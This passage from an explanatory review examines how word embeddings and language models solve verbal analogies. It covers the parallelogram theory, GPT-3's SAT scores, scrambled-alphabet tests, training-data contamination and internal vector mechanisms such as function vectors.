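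Similarity to c was still the better predictor of the words people and models produce. The top 0.1% of the vocabulary contained 84% of people's answers when ranked by similarity to c and 78% when ranked by the offset method. For the models, the figures were 89% and 86%. The offset method did better only near the top of the ranking, down to about the 33rd word for people and the 80th for models. Half of the average rank it gave people's answers came from 1% of those answers, which it ranked extremely far down.

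These findings are compatible because what makes an analogy good is a separate question from how people solve it. A good rhyme has matching final sounds, but a poet doesn't find one by comparing the ending of every word in the language. Similarly, a good analogy may tend to form a parallelogram in GloVe even if nobody solves it by addition and subtraction. Liu and colleagues draw the same distinction and present the parallelogram as a theory of which analogies people find good.

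The parallelogram leaves most of what makes an analogy good unexplained. The cosine between offsets correlated with the ratings at 0.19, so it accounts for less than 4% of their variation. Some of the rest is disagreement between raters.

Liu and colleagues also adjusted GloVe to fit parallelograms better. They grouped 4,422 word pairs by relation, combined them into 123,454 analogies and trained a single transformation of all the word vectors on these analogies. They left out word pairs that appeared in the human and model answers. After training, the offset method's first choice matched 9.8% of people's answers, up from 4.8%, and 13.0% of the models' answers, up from 6.3%. They regard this as the strongest evidence that people's judgments follow the geometry. But the training pairs came from the same classification of relations as the SemEval questions, and a language model had suggested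 many of the pairs. Training on more examples of the tested relations might well have helped another kind of rule too.

### Language models on exam questions

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, was the first to do clearly better than the average student on the 374 SAT questions, though its score depended on the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports 53.7% with no solved examples in the prompt, 59.1% with one and 65.2% with several, compared with an estimated 57% for the average student. Latent Relational Analysis had scored 56.1%, a little more than GPT-3 with no examples, but GPT-3 with several examples answered about 34 more questions correctly than that program. The crowd vote scored 81.5%, well above GPT-3's best result. ACL's page of SAT results still lists no score for GPT-3 or any later language model.

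Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a later version of GPT-3 on four existing sets of word analogies, including the SAT questions. They presented each question with its options one at a time and counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They kept each question and the model's answer in the prompt for the next question, because people also answer such questions one after another.

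GPT-3 did as well as people or better on a UCLA set covering synonyms, opposites, categories and functions, and on a similar set from 1980. It also beat the estimated student score on the SAT analogies. On a fourth set, covering categories, composition and causes, it scored slightly below people. Both people and GPT-3 did worse on that set when a and b were unlike c and d. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were about three times as high when the two pairs were alike, but with so few questions the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 8.5.

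Multiple-choice analogy tests of language models need the same controls as tests of embeddings. An option can be probable because its words go well together, regardless of the question pair. Choosing options this way barely worked on the SAT questions, but it could explain much more of a score on easier sets. Removing a and b from the question would test for this, as the nearest-neighbour baseline does for embeddings.

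Language models can also be compared with children, who often answer analogies by association. Asked to complete horse:stable::chicken:?, an adult will say *chicken coop*, but a young child may say *egg*. In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models on 872 Dutch analogies that 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had solved in an online learning program. The best model outperformed the 12-year-olds and approached estimates for adults. The models' results were less impressive once the researchers controlled for association, and they concluded that the models relied heavily on it. A score in the adult range therefore isn't enough to show that a model solves analogies as adults do.

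### Altered problems

Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had a general ability to reason by analogy, and much of their evidence came from problems without words. In a letter-string problem, for example, the solver sees *a b c d* change to *a b c e* and has to change *i j k l* in the same way, which gives *i j k m*. GPT-3 did better on these problems than 57 students did on average.

Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on sequences that appeared many times in its training text. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave GPT-3 a randomly ordered alphabet in the prompt and also used larger steps between letters. GPT-3 did poorly. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, reordered between 2 and 20 letters or replaced the letters with other symbols. Across all versions, including the normal alphabet, people solved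 75% of the problems, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. As more letters moved, people's accuracy stayed about the same while the models' accuracy fell.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled problems also test counting, because a solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. When GPT-4 could write and run code to look up the positions, it performed about as well as people.

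More recent models can often solve the scrambled problems. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 problems each. GPT-5.4 solved 99.2% of those with steps of one letter and 97.3% of those with steps of two, compared with 51.5% for people in an earlier study. The weakest model, GLM-5.3, solved 58.7% and 29.5%.

None of these studies altered the word analogies. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) extended their tests to number puzzles and stories. They left out word analogies, reasoning that language models solve them easily, probably because of the properties of the models' word embeddings. That explanation fits analogies about capitals and plurals but not exam questions, on which static embeddings scored below 50%, so it remains unclear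 why language models succeed on those.

The reply about counting in that dispute also applies to vocabulary in word analogies. A model that fails on grouch:cantankerous::palace:ornate may not know what *cantankerous* means, in which case the failure would be little evidence that it can't compare relations. An easier question about the same relation would help to show whether the problem is vocabulary or reasoning.

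The order of the options can also affect a language model's score on choice questions. Lewis and Mitchell noticed in the original data that, on 18 problems asking which of two stories was the better analogy, GPT-4 was right 16 times when the correct story came first but only 11 times when it came second. In their own tests, people showed no such effect. Anyone scoring a language model on SAT-type questions should therefore ask each question with the options in several orders.

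### Published questions in the training text

A language model's training data may include a published question and its answer. A large language model can memorise whole passages, so its answer may be recalled rather than worked out. Having the question in the training data hardly matters for a static embedding, since one more copy adds only a few counts to a table built from billions of words.

The SAT set is exposed to this risk because many of its questions came from websites. The complete set is available only on request, so the file is less likely to have been in GPT-3's training text, but individual questions could have been. Webb and colleagues defended their results on the grounds that they had invented the number puzzles and several types of letter-string problem for the study. That defence doesn't cover the word analogies, because all four sets already existed.

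New tests also become outdated quickly. The scrambled problems use a fixed alphabet first printed in *Response* in 2023, and the problems were available to download well before Long and colleagues tested models from 2026. Some of GPT-5.4's near-perfect score could come from familiarity with this material, although the model would still have to produce the right string for each of hundreds of problems. Long and colleagues recommend testing other scrambled alphabets.

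Liu and colleagues think it unlikely that their six models were copying, because many of the models' answers were ones that no person had given. For beggar:poverty::child:?, for example, models most often answered *innocence*. Such answers are weak evidence against copying, since the web contains many answers that 30 participants wouldn't think of. Writing new questions about the same relations and checking whether the score falls would be more informative.

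Questions whose answers have changed can also reveal copying. People in the 2020 study completed everest:mountain::charles:? with *prince*, but the right answer is now *king*, so a model that still answers *prince* may be repeating old text. Testers can instead invent words, as Rumelhart and Abrahamson did with their imaginary animals, and define them in the prompt before asking about them.

### Adding vectors inside a language model

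Language models might solve word analogies by using the offset method internally. This is plausible because a model keeps a running vector for each position in the text, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers need to test whether the added part works like an offset, so that the same vector turns Poland into Warsaw and China into Beijing.

In 2023 Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick reported that language models sometimes use simple vector addition to complete tasks such as naming a country's capital, putting a verb into the past tense and capitalising a word. They studied models with between 124 million and 176 billion parameters. An important step was often an addition to the vector that the model updates from layer to layer. The addition was made by the feedforward layers, which process each position in the text separately. This mechanism appeared when the model had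 to recall the answer from training, but not when it could copy the answer from the prompt.

Also in 2023, Eric Todd and colleagues described "function vectors". They gave models prompts with several examples of a relation, such as words paired with their opposites, and found that a few attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position to another, transmit a compact summary of the task. They averaged the output of these heads and added the result to the running vector while the model processed a new word with no examples. The model then tended to carry out the task on the new word.

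This resembles the offset method, but a function vector can't simply be the offset between a word and its answer, since the same offset can't lead both from *up* to *down* and from *down* to *up*. A function vector can work for opposites because it acts more like an instruction. The later layers respond to it together with the word, so its effect on *up* can differ from its effect on *down*.

Xia and Kalita could not predict GPT-J's answers about word forms by adding a vector, which supports the same conclusion. Their result is compatible with Merullo's because they tried to get from an early vector to the final one in a single step, while Merullo's additions happen in later layers, after the model has already processed the word.

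Liu and colleagues looked for parallelograms in the vectors of four open models. They took vectors for a, b, c and d from every fourth layer, both for each word alone and for the words inside the analogy, and tested how well the cosine between the offsets predicted people's ratings. The coefficient was 0.193 with GloVe. With the models' vectors for single words, it was 0.094 for Gemma-3-27B and between 0.033 and 0.041 for the other three, and it was lower still for words inside the analogy. The models' answers fit parallelograms in GloVe better than people's answers do, but the models' own vectors show the pattern only faintly.

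The test result is evidence against the simple explanation that a language model solves analogies because its word vectors already form parallelograms. It doesn't rule out vector addition at some step inside the models, because a vector that one layer adds doesn't have to equal the difference between two word vectors.

Webb and colleagues cite function vectors among the evidence that language models represent relations internally, and suggest that learning from examples in a prompt may itself be a form of analogy. It is unknown how this mechanism compares with the one in human brains. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) argues that if a general-purpose network can learn analogy only by predicting text, psychological theories that people have special innate machinery for it need stronger evidence.

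### From a right answer to reasoning

If a program completes Athens:Greece::Oslo:? with *Norway*, it almost certainly has information that connects Oslo with Norway, because a lucky guess is unlikely among tens of thousands of possible answers. A right answer is therefore good evidence of stored word knowledge, as long as the answer wasn't memorised with the question. A wrong answer doesn't show that the knowledge is missing, because other methods often find relations that the offset method misses.

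The knowledge behind a correct answer may be no more than association. For example, Norway could be the country closest to Oslo in the embedding. A consistent offset would mean that the difference between Oslo and Norway matches the difference between Athens and Greece, and an accuracy score can't establish that. Comparisons of true with shuffled pairs give good evidence of consistent offsets for inflection, but almost none for synonyms and other dictionary relations.

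Consistent offsets don't show relational reasoning, which would mean working out how a is related to b and then using that relation to choose d. An offset is fixed once training ends and doesn't depend on the other pair in the analogy. People, in contrast, interpret mother:baby as care in one analogy and as growth in another. Consistent offsets don't seem to be necessary for good answers either, since the language models that Liu and colleagues tested produced analogies that raters liked, even though the models' own vectors showed little sign of parallelograms.

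One test that comes closer to measuring reasoning keeps c and changes the relation. The answer to cat:kitten::dog:? is *puppy*, and the answer to cat:meow::dog:? is *bark*, so a program that ignores the relation can get at most one of them right. Another test keeps the relation and changes the example pair, which shouldn't change the answer. Embeddings often fail this second test. For example, the offset method found *remarry* with only one of ten example pairs. Both tests would also work for language models, particularly with invented words defined in the prompt, since a model can't have memorised those answers.
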